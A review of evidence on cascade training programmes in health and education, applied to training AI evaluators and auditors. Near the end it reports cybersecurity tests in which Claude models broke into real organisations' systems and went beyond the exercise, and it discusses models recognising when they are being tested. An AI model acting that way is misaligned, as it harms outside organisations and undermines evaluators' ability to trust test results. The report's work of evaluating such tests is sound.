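*A randomized trial of adapted versus standard versions the transdiagnostic intervention* describes a Californian trial that follows patients treated by tier 2. University trainers taught a sleep treatment to staff at community mental health centres, then prepared those staff to teach new colleagues, who form tier 2. The trial covers 53 of these colleagues and 143 of their patients, who received the treatment either immediately or after a period of usual care. This design can test whether tier 2 staff help patients, but measuring how much effectiveness is lost between tiers would also require randomly assigning some patients to the staff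 the university taught.

### Comparisons without random assignment

*Adaptation of Essential Care for Every Baby educational program* (McNelis, Prasanphanich and colleagues, 2022) describes a newborn care course that paediatric experts and then local staff taught in four Caribbean countries. The course included how to recognise signs of the Zika virus. Average scores on a 25-question test rose from 19.1 to 23.4 in the experts' classes and from 20.3 to 23.8 in the local staff's classes.

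The experts' students gained more, by a margin that was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but they also started with lower scores. Both groups closed about three-quarters of the gap between their starting score and full marks, so the apparent loss may come from the test being too easy. The local classes also had more doctors and fewer nurse-midwives, and only 18 people in them supplied scores for the comparison.

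The local trainers had learned the course about three months before they taught it, and experts coached them as they taught. Where McNelis and colleagues retested these trainers before their first class, their scores had already fallen. An AI institute could avoid this by scheduling a new trainer's first class soon after the training and having the trainer grade a few logs the week before class.

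*WhySchool project* (Moreira, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that taught school staff in Portugal about mental health. Mental health professionals gave 16 hours of training to school heads, coordinators and teachers with master's degrees. These staff then taught their colleagues for eight hours. The study includes 195 teachers from the first level of training and 593 from the second.

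Both levels knew more one to two weeks after the course, and both felt more confident about identifying students who needed help. The first level gained the most knowledge, but its teachers were more expert and it had twice as many hours, so we can't tell which made the difference. A group of 201 school health professionals got eight hours directly from the experts, but it is a poor comparison because it started out knowing more than the teachers.

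Moreira and colleagues regard the second level's gains as evidence that a well-run cascade can avoid dilution. The gains show that people can learn from recently trained colleagues. But the study had no untrained group and relied on questionnaires, so it can't show how well those teachers would have done with an expert, or whether they later spotted more students in difficulty. The two levels' equal satisfaction with the course doesn't settle this, because people who have never seen an expert teach may not notice what is missing.

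Satisfaction surveys can also hide a decline. *Evaluating a train-the-trainer approach for improving capacity for evidence-based decision making* (Yarber, Brownson and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people who had taken a US public health course from state trainers instead of its developers. It concludes that use of the course's materials stayed fairly high whoever taught it. Of the 144 respondents, 78% said the course had improved their ability to make scientifically informed decisions, and 58% said it helped them communicate with co-workers. But the figures for similar questions were 90% and 82% in an earlier survey of people who took the course between 2001 and 2004, before there were state trainers. The surveys were years apart and reached different kinds of staff, so the lower figures are weak evidence of dilution.

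### A review that counts every gain as a success

Research on nurses is less favourable than it looks. Nexø, Kingod and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of train-the-trainer programs on the continued professional development of nurses*, reviewed 11 studies and found improvement on all 13 outcomes. Ten outcomes concerned knowledge, two skills and one practice. They counted any rise after training as a benefit, however small, and did not account for how comparison groups did.

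Only one of the 11 studies compared a cascade with direct teaching by experts. In that study (Smith 1998), staff at long-term care facilities learned about mental health in old age and took a 77-question test. Average scores rose from 52.6 to 56.4 with direct teaching and from 50.7 to 51.5 in the cascade. The cascade's increase was small enough to be due to chance, but the review still counted it as a benefit.

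This is the largest loss in any of these comparisons, but it rests on a single study without random assignment. The review is inconsistent about who took the test. Its table lists the result under the training of trainers, but its discussion attributes the scores to the people those trainers taught. If the trainers took the test, the study shows that the first step failed, not that skill was lost at the second.

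*Exploring the 'train the trainer' model for delivering Making Every Contact Count* (Nichol, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) cites the review as part of its evidence that cascaded health training is at least as good as other kinds. Nexø and colleagues say, more cautiously, that there is not yet enough evidence to decide whether cascades work better than the alternatives, and call for studies that measure what nurses do in practice.

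### Passing on skills in Tanzanian schools

The trainers discussed so far all had a class to teach, but a Tanzanian programme relied on teachers to pass on what they had learned more informally. One mathematics teacher from each school attended a workshop on interactive teaching and was then supposed to introduce the techniques to colleagues. Preliminary results in *Engineering and Evaluating Cascading Effects in Teacher Training Programs* (Brunetti, Büchel and Hauck, 2023) showed no measurable effect on those colleagues.

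The organisers responded by inviting two teachers and the head from each school to a five-day workshop, with refresher meetings about twice a year. The heads attended to learn how to support the cascade. Brunetti and colleagues set out to test the new version in 200 schools, half of which would receive it.

The design separates the two tiers by having teachers who go to the workshop agree not to teach grade 4 or below, so any improvement in the fourth-grade exams should come from colleagues who learned second-hand. Observers also visit those colleagues' lessons. But the exams could miss an average benefit smaller than about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

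Some of the trained teachers may hardly have taught their colleagues, so the failure of the first version doesn't show that they taught badly. The same could happen at a company that sent one evaluator on a red-teaming course and expected the rest of the team to learn from that person. To find out, the company would have to record who taught whom and for how long, and then test the whole team.

### How much one step costs

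Three of the studies allow a rough calculation of how much the recent trainees' students gained as a share of what the experts' students gained. The counselling trial appears twice because it measured both adherence and competence.

| Measure | Experts' students gained | Recent trainees' students gained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling: adherence (out of 1) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 123% |
| Counselling: competence (out of 2) | 0.11 | 0.18 | 169% |
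| Newborn care: knowledge (out of 25) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 81% |
| Long-term care: knowledge (out of 77) | 3.8 | 0.8 | 22% |

The α in Sadki's formula compares students with their teachers, so these shares are not estimates of it. They also vary too much to average. The counselling figures deserve the most weight because of the random assignment and blind scoring, and Martino's trial is consistent with them. With a carefully prepared trainer and regular supervision, the loss over one step is probably small and may be zero, though the long-term care result suggests this may not hold for every cascade.

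None of these studies tested people at tier 3, so they can't show whether a second step reduces skill more than the first. It might, because in both randomised trials experts prepared the in-house trainers and certified or approved them before they taught. If those trainers chose and prepared the next set of trainers, a mistake in the method could pass through both steps without an expert seeing it. The nearest evidence comes from the lower tiers in Denmark, where therapists' scores held up, but with outside help and without random assignment.

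An AI institute could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning newcomers to learn from an expert, from someone the expert had taught, or from someone at tier 2, one step further from the expert. Each group would get the same hours, the same supervision and the same logs with planted faults. Graders would mark the results without knowing which group each person belonged to.

The difficulty is finding enough trainees. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 SD between two groups, the institute would need about 64 people in each. For a difference of 0.2 SD, it would need nearly 400, and more if people in the same class tended to get similar scores. Even a loss of 0.2 SD would matter if it happened at two steps in a row, because the average person at tier 3 would then do worse than about two-thirds of those at tier 1. Several institutes would probably have to use the same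 test and pool their results to detect a loss this small.

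## How many people a cascade reaches and how long their skill lasts

Even if every lesson in a cascade is taught faithfully, many of the intended people may miss the training, as in Nepal, or lose the skill within months. The trials of expert and in-house teaching provide little evidence on either problem because they mainly compared people who had completed the training. Several large health programmes have measured either how many people were reached or how long their skill lasted.

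### The Ethiopian newborn-care cascade

In 2015, Ethiopia's health ministry and its partners set out to train the midwives in every hospital in the country to care for newborns. They used Helping Babies Survive, a set of three short courses from the American Academy of Pediatrics. One, Helping Babies Breathe, teaches staff to revive a baby who isn't breathing. The others cover routine newborn care and the care of small babies.

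Weinberg, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Helping Babies Survive Training Programs*, followed the cascade down to individual hospitals. Six experienced trainers from the United States, Ethiopia and Uganda prepared the first 16 paediatricians, and another 17 took the course the next year.

| Tier | People trained | Training | Published skill results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 Ethiopian paediatricians | Four-day course | None |
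| 2 | 662 staff from 169 hospitals, nearly all midwives | Three-day regional workshop | Yes, for one of the three courses |
| 3 | 1,146 midwives | Sessions arranged by colleagues | None |

The regional workshops had one trainer for every six to eight people. Each hospital could send four people, who took home teaching materials and were supposed to train everyone else. This last step had much less support. The organisers did not name anyone to lead it, suggest a schedule or pay for it.

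About a year or more after the workshops, an interviewer asked one attendee from each hospital what had happened next. Training had taken place at 132 of the 169 hospitals (78%). Attendees from six others said that all their midwives had already attended a formal course. At the remaining 31 hospitals, training should have happened but didn't.

Together, the workshops and hospital sessions trained 1,808 people, or 69% of the midwives at these hospitals. (The paper's abstract applies the 69% to the 1,146 trained in hospitals, but the full text shows that it covers both groups.) These figures imply a total of about 2,600 midwives, so roughly 800 were not trained. Of the midwives who had not attended a workshop and depended on a colleague to teach them, only about 58% got any training.

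At the 31 hospitals without training, nearly everyone interviewed knew they were supposed to teach their colleagues. Lack of time and lack of money were each a problem at 23 of these hospitals, and interviewees at 13 mentioned that they couldn't offer tea or coffee. Some attendees wanted more help with learning to teach, or a letter telling hospital managers why the training mattered. Most of these problems would have been cheap to fix. An AI institute could ask each employer to name a trainer, a date and paid hours for teaching colleagues before accepting anyone from that employer on a course.

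The cascade cost about $355,800, or $197 for each of the 1,808 people. Regional workshops accounted for about $250,800 and donated equipment for most of the rest. The total leaves out the cost of preparing the paediatricians and any extra costs of the hospital sessions, which Weinberg and colleagues think were negligible. In the $197 average, a midwife who learned at lunchtime meetings counts the same as one who spent three days at a workshop. If the hospital sessions had taught nothing, the cost would have been about $537 for each person who learned anything.

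The study did not test the midwives in the last tier, so nobody knows how much the sessions taught them. At the regional workshops, 93% of the 389 people with recorded results passed a practical test, and the pass rate on a written test rose from 51% to 84%. Fewer than 60% of attendees had results for either test. Both tests covered only Helping Babies Breathe, because there was no time to test the other two courses. Weinberg and colleagues call the cascade an effective way to spread the training, which is fair only as a description of its reach.

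Even the reach is uncertain, since the attendees decided for themselves what counted as training, which could mean very little. *Structured on-the-job training to improve retention of newborn resuscitation skills* (Drake, Bishanga and colleagues, 2019) describes another programme, in Tanzania, where health workers took a one-day Helping Babies Breathe course and promised to train their colleagues. Supervisors who visited a few weeks later learned that most had only told their colleagues about the course, and in many facilities the practice mannequin was still in its packaging.

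### The malaria-treatment cascade in Nigeria

Sadki's *Evaluation of a capacity building intervention on malaria treatment for children* criticises a Nigerian cascade for reaching only 54% of the health workers who treated children with fever. The figure comes from *Evaluation of a capacity building intervention on malaria treatment for under-fives* (Jegede, Willey and colleagues, 2020) and is less exact than it sounds.

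National specialists helped Niger State prepare trainers, who then taught health workers in three-day courses and were meant to supervise them afterwards. The study compared 14 health facilities in a rural district that had this programme with 14 in a rural district that did not. A year after the training, the researchers surveyed 171 health workers and observed the treatment of 840 children under five.

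In the programme district, 54% of health workers reported recent malaria training. But 34% in the other district did too, so some of the 54% may have taken a different course. The 54% could also be too low. An earlier survey counted training as recent only if it took place in the previous six months, and if the later survey did the same, it would have missed people trained before then. Jegede and colleagues describe the reach as "about half", and the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

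All 14 facilities in the programme district had at least one person with malaria training, so counting facilities would have put the reach at 100%. Sadki says the training stopped with the heads of facilities. Jegede and colleagues found that it missed staff within facilities, but did not trace where it stopped.

| | Programme district | Comparison district |
|---|---|---|
| Children with fever who got a rapid malaria test | 56% | 36% |
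| Children who tested positive and got a recommended drug | 90% | 85% |
| Children who tested negative and got no malaria drug | 37% | 93% |

The differences in testing and in the treatment of children with malaria could easily be due to chance. The programme district did much worse with children who tested negative. Its health workers usually withheld the recommended drugs, as they should have, but often gave another malaria drug instead.

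Low reach may be part of the explanation, but the study can't confirm this because its survey forms did not identify health workers reliably enough to compare trained workers with untrained ones. The recommended drugs were in stock on only about half of the days when researchers visited, and 43% of the facilities in the programme district had none on any visit. The follow-up also seems to have added little, since facilities in both districts received about three supervision visits in six months. The study compared only two districts, one with the programme and one without, so some other local difference could also be responsible.

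### The tuberculosis programme in Malawi

In Malawi, paid health workers without professional qualifications provide most outpatient care for tuberculosis. A training programme taught them to explain the disease, ask patients about missed treatment and help with side effects. *Impact of a tuberculosis treatment adherence intervention versus usual care* (Puchalski Ritchie, van Lettow and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 51 health centres to the programme and 52 to continue as usual.

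Each centre in the programme was supposed to send one worker on a week-long course, and that worker was then supposed to give colleagues at least eight hours of training over four months. *Process evaluation of an implementation strategy* (Puchalski Ritchie, Kip and colleagues, 2021) reports that 152 of 256 eligible workers (59%) completed this training in the initial training period. The share ranged from nobody at some centres to everyone at others. Six other centres could not take part, in most cases because their trainer had missed the course.

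Workers who declined said they did so mainly because they would not be paid to attend. All the trainers reported giving the complete course, but interviews with their colleagues showed that a few had shortened it or never offered it. "We didn't have a serious training," one worker said. An institute that relied on its trainers' reports would miss such cases.

The programme had no significant effect on whether patients completed their treatment or were cured. The best estimate was a 35% increase in the odds of success, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7% decrease to a 98% increase. Outcome records were missing for 40% of patients at the programme's centres and 21% at the others, so the trial was a weak test of whether the training helped.

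An earlier pilot went more smoothly. *A knowledge translation intervention to improve tuberculosis care and outcomes in Malawi* (Puchalski Ritchie, Schull and colleagues, 2015) tested the training at seven centres in one district, where only about four or five participants failed to finish. Like the larger programme, the pilot had no significant effect on patients, although its centres treated just 30 patients during the study. The pilot didn't pay its trainers, so lack of payment alone can't explain why the larger programme struggled. A forecast of reach based on the pilot would probably have been far higher than 59%. AI institutes should be careful about forecasts based on a first class of keen volunteers.

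### Knowledge and skill after seven months

Researchers have also studied how long skill lasts after Helping Babies Breathe, the resuscitation course used in Ethiopia. Bang, Patel and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Babies Breathe (HBB) training*, tested staff at 71 health facilities in India and Kenya. To avoid a longer cascade, the organisers prepared at least one trainer for each facility. In a four-day course, the new trainers practised teaching while experts watched, and anyone who wasn't ready got extra help.

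These 105 trainers taught 2,227 people. The results cover the 835 who regularly attended births and later took a half-day refresher. To pass the full practical test, they had to revive a mannequin and get at least 14 of 18 steps right, including four essential ones. The written test had 17 multiple-choice questions.

| Share who passed | Before the course | Just after it | About seven months later | After the refresher |
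|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written test | 74% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Ventilating a mannequin | 5% | 97% | Not tested | 97% |
| Full practical test | Not tested | 99% | 81% | 99% |

Before the course, most staff could pass the written test, but hardly any could ventilate a mannequin properly. Seven months later, staff still did well on the written test, but almost a fifth now failed the practical one, even though facilities had encouraged daily practice and trainers had visited monthly. The refresher restored the pass rate, but the published results don't show for how long.

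After adjusting for other differences, Bang and colleagues found no reliable link between how many births people attended and whether they lost their skill. At hospitals that offered caesareans around the clock, 28% of those who had passed the practical test later failed it, compared with 12% at facilities that offered no caesareans. Bang and colleagues suspect that busy staff, especially doctors, practised less. An AI evaluator who reads logs every day could likewise lose the ability to spot sabotage if almost none of those logs contain any.

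The 81% may be too high for the whole group of 2,227, because it leaves out people who did not regularly attend births. A pass rate also does not show smaller losses, since someone who fell from 18 correct steps to 14 could still pass.

Knowledge can fade too. *Knowledge Improvement After a Neonatal Resuscitation Course in a Low-Resource Setting* tested 38 health workers in Côte d'Ivoire, who did worse on a written test three months after the course than immediately after it. In Nepal, *Effect of a scaled-up quality improvement intervention on health workers’ competence* found that both knowledge and practical skill fell over six months but stayed above the required standard. Even so, a good score on a written test is poor evidence that someone can still do the job.

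### Practice after the course

Skill can also fade much faster than it did in India and Kenya. In the Tanzanian programme with the unopened mannequins, average practical scores fell from 80.5% to 70.7% within four to six weeks. The organisers responded with a 13-page practice guide and gave one person at each facility an extra day of training in running practice sessions. Each session usually covered a single skill and lasted 10 to 15 minutes. In the regions that used this approach, scores fell only from 81.3% to 77.6%.

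The practice probably helped, but the comparison is imperfect because the two approaches ran in different regions and years. Drake and colleagues also had both scores for 53% of the people trained under the old approach and 74% under the new one, so part of the difference could come from who was available for the second test.

Longer refreshers may suit people who work far apart. *Retention and use of newborn resuscitation skills* found that midwives in rural Ghana lost skill more slowly after a two-day refresher than after their first course, which they had taken a year earlier. The midwives also recorded each birth, which may have helped them reflect on their work. Supervision after a workshop can also help, as the Swedish trial found.

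People who keep a skill may still not use it. *Cost-Effectiveness of the “Helping Babies Breathe” Program in a Missionary Hospital* describes a rural Tanzanian hospital where only half of the birth attendants could attend the one-day course. Seven months later, staff did better in simulations than before the course, but they did not ventilate more real babies and were less likely to stimulate a baby immediately after birth. If AI evaluators were tested on prepared logs, an expert would also need to reread some of their real work.

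### What a programme has to count

To judge a cascade, its organisers need to know how many of the intended people it reached, how well the last tier performs on a practical test, and how well those same people perform months later. The four main programmes described here collected different parts of this information.

| Programme | Reach | Performance of the last tier | Performance months later |
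|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn care, Ethiopia | 69% of midwives | Not tested | Not tested |
| Malaria, Nigeria | About half of health workers | No test after the course reported | Observed after a year, but not linked to training |
| Tuberculosis, Malawi | 59% of eligible workers | No skill test reported | Patients' outcomes only |
| Resuscitation, India and Kenya | 2,227 people, share not reported | 99% passed | 81% passed |

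Suppose a cascade reached 69% of its intended trainees, as in Ethiopia, and 81% of those reached could still pass a practical test after seven months, as in India and Kenya. Of every 100 intended trainees, 56 would have the skill, 31 would never have been trained, and 13 would have been trained but no longer meet the standard. This could happen even if 99% of those trained had passed an exam on the last day of the course.

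Before the first class, an AI institute would therefore need to list everyone it meant to train. Without that list, it could not tell how many people it had missed, even if it knew how many certificates it had issued. The list should also record who has left the work, since about a third of the therapists who qualified in Norway were no longer practising with a valid certificate.

The institute could then test a random sample of the last tier on logs with planted faults, and repeat the test with new logs about six months later. A sample of 100 people would usually give a pass rate within about ten percentage points of the true figure. If the institute could run only one round, it would learn more from the later one, because poor results would reveal a problem whether people had forgotten the skill or never learned it.

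## Whether the people who certify trainees stay consistent

A pass rate from the last tier means little if the people who mark the test have changed their standard. Trainees can become less skilled while the pass rate stays the same if examiners grow more lenient each year, and a good course can seem to be getting worse if they grow stricter. The developers of GenerationPMTO, the parenting programme that Norway adopted, have published five years of checks on their scorers.

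### How the parenting programme checks its scorers

*Five-year fidelity assessment of an evidence-based parenting program (GenerationPMTO)* (Sigmarsdóttir, Domenech Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) describes the system as it ran from 2016 to 2020. A reference team of five people, including the treatment's developer, has worked together since 2010. About ten times a year, each member watches a 10- to 15-minute clip of a therapy session and scores it from 1 to 9 in each of the programme's five categories. Members write down their reasons and don't see each other's scores until everyone has finished. The team then meets, compares the scores with the manual and agrees on a final score for each category.

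The developers' organisation has a second team of scorers, and seven more teams are in Canada, Denmark, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and the US states of Kansas and Michigan. These teams hold similar meetings about clips of their own therapists. The team leaders take turns joining the reference team, and difficult cases sometimes lead to changes in the manual.

Each year, the scorers in these teams take a test in which they score four clips that the reference team has already scored. To pass, they must be within one point of the reference on at least 80% of their scores for three of the four clips. Anyone who fails the test, or falls short on two occasions in a row, gets retraining.

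Scoring a clip takes three to four times as long as watching it, and a meeting lasts about an hour and a half. Ten meetings a year would take each scorer 20 to 25 hours, or about three working days. Even a small AI institute could spare its examiners for that long to score excerpts from agent logs.

### What five years of checks found

Members of the reference team scored 88% to 98% of clips closely enough, meaning that at least four of their five scores were within one point of the agreed scores. This is less impressive because certified therapists in Norway average about 7, so a scorer who gave every clip a 7 would often be within one point. The members had also helped to set the agreed scores, which probably pulled those scores towards their own.

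The intraclass correlation is harder to score well on by guessing. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences in the work rather than from disagreement between scorers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means the scores barely distinguish good work from bad. The scorer who always gave a 7 would get about 0. The programme expects each scorer to reach 0.65 every year, and the researchers count 0.75 or more as excellent.

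| Year | Scorers with results | Reached 0.65 | Reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34 | 91% | 85% |
| 2017 | 51 | 94% | 76% |
| 2018 | 49 | 98% | 86% |
| 2019 | 41 | 98% | 71% |
| 2020 | 51 | 98% | 78% |

These figures cover the developers' second team and the seven local teams. About 96% of the yearly results reached 0.65, and the lowest was 0.59. The share of excellent results varied without a clear trend. Local scorers can therefore stay close to a central standard for years after the developers hand over control, at least when they meet regularly and take a test.

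The published figures probably make the scorers look somewhat better than they are. The calculation leaves out each scorer's worst clip, to allow for one bad day. The test uses only clips on which the reference team largely agreed, so it doesn't measure how scorers handle difficult sessions. The statistic also measures the reliability of the average of two sets of scores, presumably the scorer's and the reference team's, which is higher than the reliability of one set. A value of 0.65 for the average corresponds to about 0.48 for a single scorer. Several of the researchers helped develop or run the programme. They had no data on how often scorers needed retraining.

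A bigger gap is that the test compares everyone with the reference team. If that team slowly became more lenient and the others followed, the agreement figures would stay high. The manual makes this less likely. The team could check directly by rescoring clips from ten years ago without seeing the original scores, but the study reports no such check.

The dates also limit what the study can show about Norway, where therapists' average scores fell in 2003 and recovered in 2006. Good agreement from 2016 onwards makes it less likely that careless scoring produced the high average in 2017, but it can't show whether the scorers of 2017 would have given the same marks as those of 2003.

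### Why a small check says little

The trial at US college counselling centres checked its raters on a much smaller scale. Raghavan and colleagues report a reliability of 0.72, above the parenting programme's minimum of 0.65, but the estimate comes from only nine recordings and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.91. The true reliability could be low enough that more than half of the variation in scores is noise, or high enough that it hardly matters which rater scores a recording.

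The raters didn't know how each therapist had trained, so noisy scoring shouldn't have favoured either group. But it would have made a real difference between them harder to detect.

Two raters would both have to score roughly 90 recordings to estimate a reliability of about 0.72 to within 0.1. An AI institute that had a second examiner mark five or ten exams a year would learn very little about whether its examiners agreed. It could pool the results over several years, but the standard might change in that time.

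### Who may audit an AI system

AI auditing has no comparable system for checking its assessors, and often no agreed definition of who they are. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits that look beyond the AI model to how a system's parts interact with each other and with the people and organisations around them. Over half named no explicit auditor role, and those that mentioned an auditor usually left out the person's position, qualifications and skills.

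Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, so two auditors could examine the same system and measure different things. Davis and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where outside auditors must complete training in the industry's quality standard.

The review is a better guide to research on auditing than to what audit firms do now. About two-thirds of the documents proposed or outlined an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and the searches ended in November 2024. Davis and colleagues also left out formal standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has since published some of the rules for auditors.

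One of these, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to firms that certify companies' AI management systems, the policies and procedures that govern a company's use of AI. The standard specifies the expertise that certifiers need in each role, according to *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* from BSI, the British standards body. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. For example, CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that Aprio, an accounting and advisory firm, gained accreditation in July.

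*Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, lets certifiers lecture on public courses if they provide only generic, publicly available information. The permission doesn't extend to courses for a particular client. A cascade has a similar conflict of interest if trainers certify their own students, because a failed student makes the trainer look bad.

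This kind of accreditation is useful, but it covers how a company manages AI rather than how its models behave. Requirements for knowledge and experience also don't show whether two qualified auditors would reach the same verdict on the same evidence.

### The case for minimum qualifications and independent review

The White House accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, and Desai wants AI companies to set minimum qualifications. Desai also wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting, such as when a firm has helped design the safety controls it will assess. Assessors would also explain their methods and have someone independent review the quality of their work.

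Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work in an industry that could profit from stricter rules.

Even so, undercutting could lower standards without any individual auditor becoming more lenient. Companies choose and pay their auditors, so lenient audit firms may win more contracts. Those firms would then grow faster and train more of the next generation, and after a few years the typical auditor would be more lenient.

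Minimum qualifications wouldn't prevent leniency, because even a highly qualified auditor can be lenient. Independent review would help more if the reviewers re-examined some of the evidence instead of only checking that the paperwork was complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an audit role, in either direction.

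Another option is to certify auditors' methods, but the UK government warns that this could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. Regular scoring meetings avoid both problems because the assessors can disagree openly and revise their manual as models change.

### When several evaluators judge the same thing

A few exercises have compared the results of different AI evaluators. In late 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first measured 89.9% accuracy, while the UK's measured 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer. Singapore's corrected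 score was 96.2%.

A reading test produced a larger gap that had no such fix. The US institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The US team wrote more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the others used basic instructions. None of these choices was a mistake, but if each institute taught its own habits to a cascade of trainees, a company could raise its model's score by nine points just by changing evaluators.

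By the network's third exercise, in 2025, the institutes had improved how they worked together. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* explains that those testing cybersecurity skills first ran the same baseline tests to make their set-ups consistent, then divided up the remaining work. This saved effort but gave them fewer independent results to compare.

The exercise compared two AI judges with human annotators on whether agents had behaved safely. One judge disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the humans. An institute that used such a judge as its reference could train its examiners to be lenient too.

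The network, now called NAAIMES, has since published shared advice that includes steps for running and debugging an evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026). Following the same steps should prevent mismatches like the one on the mathematics test, but it is less likely to settle disagreements about what the evidence means.

Two studies show how much the type of evidence can matter. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored published evaluation reports, and pairs scored some of the same material separately. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls. Both studies used four-level scales.

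| What people scored | Pairs of scores | Identical | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation reports | 390 | 85% | 96% |
| Security controls | 30 | 60% | 97% |

The security assessors gave different scores in two cases out of five, but the two groups look equally consistent if scores within one level of each other count as agreement. The assessors mostly disagreed when a document described a control but nothing showed that the software enforced it. An AI auditor often has to decide whether to believe such a description. The researchers resolved doubtful cases by giving the lower score, a rule that any examiner could learn quickly.

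Open-ended audits are harder to score consistently. When Shenoy and colleagues had several people audit the same research records, the auditors seldom found the same faults. No one appears to have published a study of how well certified AI auditors' verdicts on the same system agree, let alone one that repeats the test a few years later.

Some of the materials for such a test already exist. Kim and colleagues wrote a rubric for grading each part of an AI project as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Members of their own team did the grading in the trials, so it would be useful next to have separate teams grade the same system. If the results were good enough to publish, each auditor's latest score could go on the form that *Audit Cards* proposes, which already covers how the auditors were selected.

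Logs with planted faults would also let an AI institute measure whether its examiners were right, as well as whether they agreed. The parenting programme couldn't do this, because a therapy session has no correct score beyond what experts agree on. Checking whether examiners are right matters because those who learned from the same person may all miss the same fault and still agree closely.

Sharing the test material could be difficult. European privacy rules that took effect in 2018 stopped the parenting programme's scorers outside Europe from viewing European clips. European teams now take the annual test on clips from elsewhere, with fewer to choose from. AI companies may likewise refuse to let rival firms' auditors see real logs. Institutes could make artificial logs instead, but they would need to check periodically that examiners who agree on the artificial logs also agree on real ones.

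## How far AI evaluation resembles the skills that were studied

Most of the evidence on cascades comes from studies of people who revive newborns, counsel clients or teach children. How far it applies to AI evaluation depends on how much of the work a manual can cover, how soon mistakes become visible, whether the subject of a test behaves differently because it is being tested, and how fast the content changes. AI evaluation also involves several jobs, some of which suit cascade training much better than others.

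### Fixed steps and open conversation

Reviving a newborn is close to a fixed procedure. The practical test in India and Kenya had 18 steps, and 99% of staff passed it right after a short course. Motivational interviewing, the method taught in the Swedish trial, requires far more judgement.

*Fidelity of a Motivational Interviewing Intervention for Improving Return to Work* (Løchting, Hagen and colleagues, 2021) followed social insurance caseworkers in Norway who used motivational interviewing with people on sick leave for muscle and joint problems. Fifteen caseworkers took a six-day course with role play, and a manual set out the themes for two meetings with each client. An experienced trainer then offered group supervision every two months, and caseworkers could discuss scores from their recordings by telephone.

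Three experienced trainers assessed 21 recorded sessions. Adherence to the manual averaged 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means "to a large degree". Competence was much weaker. On the overall rating, most fell below "beginning proficiency", and only 33% to 38% reached full competence on each of the three ratings. (The paper describes these as shares of caseworkers, but only eight people made recordings, and the figures match seven and eight of the 21 sessions.)

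The caseworkers mostly covered the right topics without handling the conversation well. The three trainers who scored the sessions had taught or supervised the caseworkers and might have been generous, but an independent centre scored the same sessions and reached similar results.

The study was small, and half of the eight main caseworkers left within a year. Some caseworkers saw very few clients, so they had little chance to practise. The independent centre's scores mostly rose over time, but only three people were still making recordings by the last round, so we can't tell whether people improved or the weaker ones left.

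The contrast with newborn care may exaggerate how much the two skills differ. Staff could pass the resuscitation test by completing 14 of the 18 steps, which may be an easier standard than competence in interviewing. The amount of training also matters. Norway's family therapists need at least as much judgement as the caseworkers did, and each generation met the standard after training for 18 months with coaches who watched their videos. A cascade can apparently pass on judgement if it gives each tier enough time and coaching.

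### How soon mistakes show

An AI evaluator can make a serious mistake and not find out for months. By contrast, a midwife who ventilates a baby badly can see within seconds that the chest isn't rising, and a counsellor may notice a client withdrawing or hear the mistake later on a recording.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The same outside partner built all four. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model online.

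One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. An earlier AI-assisted search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but not the set containing this incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. A trainer who learned the faulty set-up in January could have taught it to several classes by August.

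In another case, the problem was in the standard procedure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns the UK AI Security Institute's tests of how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is.

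A trainee who followed the old procedure perfectly would have taken the same risk. AI evaluators are still correcting their methods, so trainees need to know the reason for each step, and the experts need a way to send corrections to every tier.

Practice logs with planted faults would give trainees much faster feedback, because a coach could tell them the same day what they had missed. But this works only for faults that someone already knows how to plant.

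### Models that may recognise a test

Unlike a newborn, an AI model can sometimes tell a test from a real situation, an ability called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models is low, but lists among its limitations the possibility that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

A model that behaves well throughout a test may be safe, or it may have detected that it was being tested. The evaluator has to judge how much the result applies to ordinary use, and can't do that just by following the procedure correctly.

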